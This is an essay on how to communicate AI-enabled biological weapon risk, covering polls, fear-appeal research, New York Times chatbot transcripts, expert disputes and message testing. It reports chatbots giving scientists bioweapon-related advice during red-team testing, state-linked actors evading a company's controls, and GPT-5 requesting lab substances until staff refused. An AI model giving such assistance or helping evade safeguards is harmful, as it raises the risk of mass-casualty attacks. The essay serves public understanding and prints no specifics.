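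Respondents to another survey seemed optimistic about AI's effect on biosecurity. The Seismic Foundation asked 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland where AI would do good or harm. According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they expected the greatest benefit in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". The post suggests that most of them were probably thinking of the next COVID-19, not engineered pathogens.

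That explanation fits the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed a panel chosen to represent American adults. Early in 2026, 57% of the 1,330 respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected good than harm. Readers may therefore think of vaccines if a writer uses the word "biosecurity" without explaining it.

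Polls about pandemics and preparedness leave AI out. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 55% and a pandemic by 26%, but respondents could have had a natural pandemic in mind. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reported a poll for the group Defend Forgotten America, in which 9% of respondents called the country "extremely prepared" for a biological threat and 44% called it "somewhat prepared". An equally accurate headline could have been "Most Say the US Is at Least Somewhat Prepared".

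None of these questions isolates AI-enabled biological attacks. A better one might be:

How likely is it that someone will use AI to help carry out a biological attack in the next five years? You can also say you have not heard enough to judge.

A pollster could first ask a random half of the sample what worries them about AI, without giving examples. The answers would show how many people think of biological harm without being prompted.

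### What alarming messages do

Frightening messages, on average, move people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, although some writers fear that they make people stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people, found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw such a message would score higher on these measures than one who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

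"Appealing to Fear", a 2015 meta-analysis of messages that use fear to persuade, found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one.

Many of these studies concerned personal health, where a reader can get vaccinated or stop smoking. Hardly anyone can take a similar step against an engineered pathogen, so the nearest equivalent is to tell readers what governments and companies could do and how to ask for it. The meta-analysis also measured persuasion, and a message can persuade people while leading them to overestimate the danger.

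Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about appeals to fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of human extinction tend to fail because reminders of death make people defensive, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

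This method ranks messages against one another, so the top-ranked message might still not change anyone's mind. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular sentence lowered the score for mental health. The results for weapons of mass destruction do not separate out biological weapons. Appeal matters most for the team's goal of mobilising the public, but someone who wants to inform people also needs to know what readers believe afterwards.

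Other experiments also leave out biology. Huber describes research by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich, who found that warnings of AI catastrophe do not distract people from AI's present harms. In October 2025, Travis M.'s team randomly gave 403 Americans either short definitions of 16 worries about AI or the same definitions with longer descriptions and examples (*Study Report*). The team had searched the internet for common worries, but its list did not include biological weapons.

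No randomised experiment cited here tests how a message about AI and biological weapons changes what people believe. Until someone runs one, advice on such messages has to be based on health campaigns and messages about other dangers of AI.

### The New York Times transcripts

In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (New York Times, 29 April 2026), Dance reported that scientists had shared more than a dozen alarming conversations with chatbots. The Malaysian newspaper The Star also published the full text, as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

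The scientists themselves chose to withhold some of the material. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its chatbot, asked the Times not to name the pathogen in his conversation or give other specifics. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, withheld some conversations because he thought they were too dangerous to share. Esvelt had also packed the box of test tubes that a colleague took to the White House meeting in 2023.

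The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical answers could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI. These comments suggest a danger from people who already have some skill, but most public discussion of chatbots is about novices.

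The companies disputed the danger, and Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

There was a good case for publishing. Relman thought his client's fixes didn't go far enough, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. Without press coverage, the public would have had to rely on companies to decide which failures mattered. Esvelt and others hoped scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

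The argument against the Times article is that, for several conversations, it printed the kind of target or method that the chatbot had discussed. Readers did not need this to understand that safeguards had failed, and an expert's remark that an idea is realistic creates an attention hazard. Caveats can also get lost when others repeat a story. SFist's summary was a fraction of the original's length and included one of the scenarios.

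The report also left out facts that readers needed to judge the evidence. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the Times did not report how many harmless or useless ones they had discarded. It also did not include a comparison with a search engine. It did report that most experts consider a major catastrophe unlikely, and that there have been a few dozen attacks since 1970, all fairly small. But it left the research on how little chatbots help with the full range of laboratory work until near the end.

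On balance, the Times was right to publish the story and wrong to print several of the examples. It could have written something like this:

Scientists showed us more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots answered questions about several stages of a biological attack. Seven outside experts read them, and at least one thought some answers could help a skilled person. Other scientists doubt that an amateur could act on the answers. We are not describing the conversations further.

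The Times also reported a case that comes closer to a real attack than those behind the account bans Anthropic announced in September. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor accused of plotting for the Islamic State group and trying to extract a toxin. A lead investigator told the paper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. No attack took place, and the article does not establish that the answers helped. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online.

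### The dispute over reassurance

By September 2026, specialists were arguing about how to answer members of the public who asked whether they should worry. On X, Esvelt asked his colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". The economics writer Noah Smith quoted the appeal in his newsletter, Noahpinion, where he calls AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity.

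Smith's best argument is that strong defences will take years to build, so people should prepare for what AI will be able to do by then. He adds that experts in other fields have repeatedly underestimated AI. By his account, a leading mathematician predicted in October that a famous problem would probably remain unsolved until 2050, and AI solved it within weeks. Esvelt argues that a model can combine findings from more specialities than any one person knows, and he says a chatbot has already taught him something new about weapons. Outsiders cannot check this last claim because he has rightly withheld the details.

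The sceptics also have a strong case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* presented an early version in 2024, and El Destape's *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?* ("Can AI create biological weapons?") gives several more recent ones. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models says that making a working virus takes materials, equipment and technical knowledge that no chat can replace. The biologist François Belloux thinks biological weapons are unattractive to most attackers because they are hard to direct. According to Smith, the futurist Ramez Naam believes that even AI could not create a civilisation-ending virus.

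In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist who writes for the public, explains that viruses tend to be either very lethal or very contagious. She thinks it is very hard, though possible, to get around this trade-off. Smallpox was both very lethal and very contagious, which supports her caution about calling it impossible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an estimate that it killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520.

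The two sides disagree less about the present than their headlines suggest. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Drew Endy of Stanford told the New York Times that today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, though he thought this could change as models built for biology improve. Esvelt himself wrote that "AI isn't there yet". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines people who see a danger now with people who only expect one.

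Jetelina and Smith disagree more about how long laboratory work will remain an obstacle. Jetelina expects physical work to be necessary "for the foreseeable future". Smith replies that AI companies are buying robotic laboratories and large amounts of biological data, though he accepts that models trained on little biological data soon stop improving. Jason Kelly of Ginkgo Bioworks tested whether GPT-5 could take control of a laboratory it was directing. GPT-5 failed because the staff refused to give it the substances it requested. This shows that people can act as a safeguard, but the result comes from one company's laboratory. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that an AI could pay someone to do the laboratory work. Trials with current models would be more informative than further argument.

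The hardest disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Smith thinks it is foolish to demand proof before acting, since the proof might be the catastrophe itself. Sceptics can answer that this reasoning would justify almost any restriction, because nobody can prove a future danger is impossible. How much proof to demand should depend on how much of a burden the measure imposes. Screening DNA orders is cheap and also helps against attackers who don't use AI, so a modest risk is enough to justify it. Smith also wants the US government and AI companies to monitor every biology laboratory in the world, without waiting for other countries to agree. That would intrude on a great deal of legitimate research, so it needs much stronger evidence.

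Smith's numbers are not that evidence, because they are hypothetical. He imagines that better simulations might raise the chance of a "doomsday" weapon working the first time from 0.000001% to 0.1%, a 100,000-fold increase.

An expert can still answer a journalist without choosing a side:

I think today's chatbots add little to the danger from most would-be attackers. I can't promise the same of later models, and some of the defences we would need take years to build.

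Smith found that Naam took his warning more seriously once they discussed remedies. This was a single conversation, and Smith had an interest in how it went, but his account fits the research on fear appeals. An expert who has another ten seconds to speak should name a remedy.

### Whether companies are advertising their own power

Jetelina also raises the suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a ploy to make their products seem powerful before the companies sell shares to the public. She guesses that the answer is "somewhere in the middle". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies choose which test results and misuse cases to announce, and a model that could help make a weapon also sounds capable of valuable research.

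Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the people building AI express this fear privately as well as in public. This is some evidence that they are sincere, but their private remarks also become publicity when a news site reports them.

After the April transcripts, the companies insisted that their chatbots had not given anyone enough to cause harm. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge, that they only want to look dangerous, because they could have welcomed the story. Their September statements were also mixed. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic described its five cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of state-linked actors pursuing significant dual-use research and routinely evading the company's controls.

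An AI company gains most if people believe that AI in general is powerful and that its own product is safe. Its statements can serve that interest and still be true. Journalists should therefore ask who outside the company has checked a claim, and whether the company would have published the opposite result. The 2025 wet-lab trial is a useful example because an industry body helped pay for it and its main result did not make the industry look impressive.

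Independent writers can also overstate a company's claim. Under the heading "What we know", Jetelina wrote that people are already trying to use AI to do harm and cited Anthropic's cases, but Anthropic had said that intent is difficult to determine. She also named the pathogens and toxins involved, which her readers did not need to know. Her format still suits the public, because separate lists of what experts know and do not know make the uncertainty clear.

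### Rewriting a headline

Many people read only the headline, which can become more or less alarming without any new evidence. The English headline of an MIT Technology Review article called the prospect of AI-enabled biological weapons "a wake-up call for biotech". The Japanese edition's headline was far more alarming, even though the summary below it noted that quite a few scientists think current measures are sufficient. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) is a milder headline, but it would fit almost any story on the subject from the past three years.

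The Times headline, "A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons", contains real news. Its weak point is "how to make", which suggests complete instructions that work. The article itself describes one long answer as not entirely accurate and says that users would need some real-world expertise. A better version might be:

**Chatbots Gave Scientists Bioweapons Advice; Acting on It Still Takes Expertise**

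This is two words longer. It keeps the surprising fact that widely used products gave the advice, and "still" warns that the limit may not last. It doesn't imply that everyone is safe, because some attackers have expertise. An editor with room for a line underneath could add the companies' reply:

Seven outside experts reviewed the conversations. The companies say the answers would not enable someone to cause harm.

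### Testing a message before release

Writers are poor judges of how strangers will understand them, so they should test a message on readers first. Specialists should check it for hazardous details before anyone else sees it, because the test is itself a kind of publication. The message might be a short public notice like this one:

AI can answer expert questions about biology, and specialists worry that it will help more people cause harm. As of November 2026, we know of no biological attack that AI has enabled, and the difficulty of laboratory work still stops many people. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the danger with or without AI. Bills in Congress would require them.

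The writer can begin by asking five to ten people who know nothing about the subject to read the notice aloud and say what they think it means. This will reveal most of the confusing words. The writer can then ask a larger group the questions below.

| Question | What the writer should look for |
|---|---|
| What did you just read, in your own words? | The main claim and at least one of its limits |
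| Has AI already enabled a biological attack? | "None that anyone knows of" |
| How likely is such an attack next year: 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or less? | Whether the message moved people's answers, and in which direction |
| What could reduce the risk, and who could do it? | A real measure and someone with the power to take it |
| What would you look up next? | Curiosity about laws or evidence, and not about a particular organism or method |

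The larger test needs a comparison group that reads nothing about AI and biology, because people already have ideas about how likely an attack is. If 30% of those who read the notice say that AI has already enabled an attack, compared with 10% of the comparison group, the notice has created a false belief, even if readers call it clear and convincing. If readers can recall the danger but not a remedy, the writer should make the remedy more specific before making the danger more vivid.

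To compare two drafts, the writer should assign readers to them at random. With about 400 readers per draft, the writer has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 45% and 55% correct answers. A small organisation that cannot afford this can still do the interviews, but it should not choose a draft because it scored slightly better with 20 people. Asking the recall question again a week later also helps, because by then readers may remember only the frightening part.

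The writer should also test a press release, for instance by giving it to two colleagues who have not worked on it and asking each to write a headline within five minutes. If neither headline mentions the limits, the writer should move the most important one into the first sentence, where a hurried journalist is more likely to see it.
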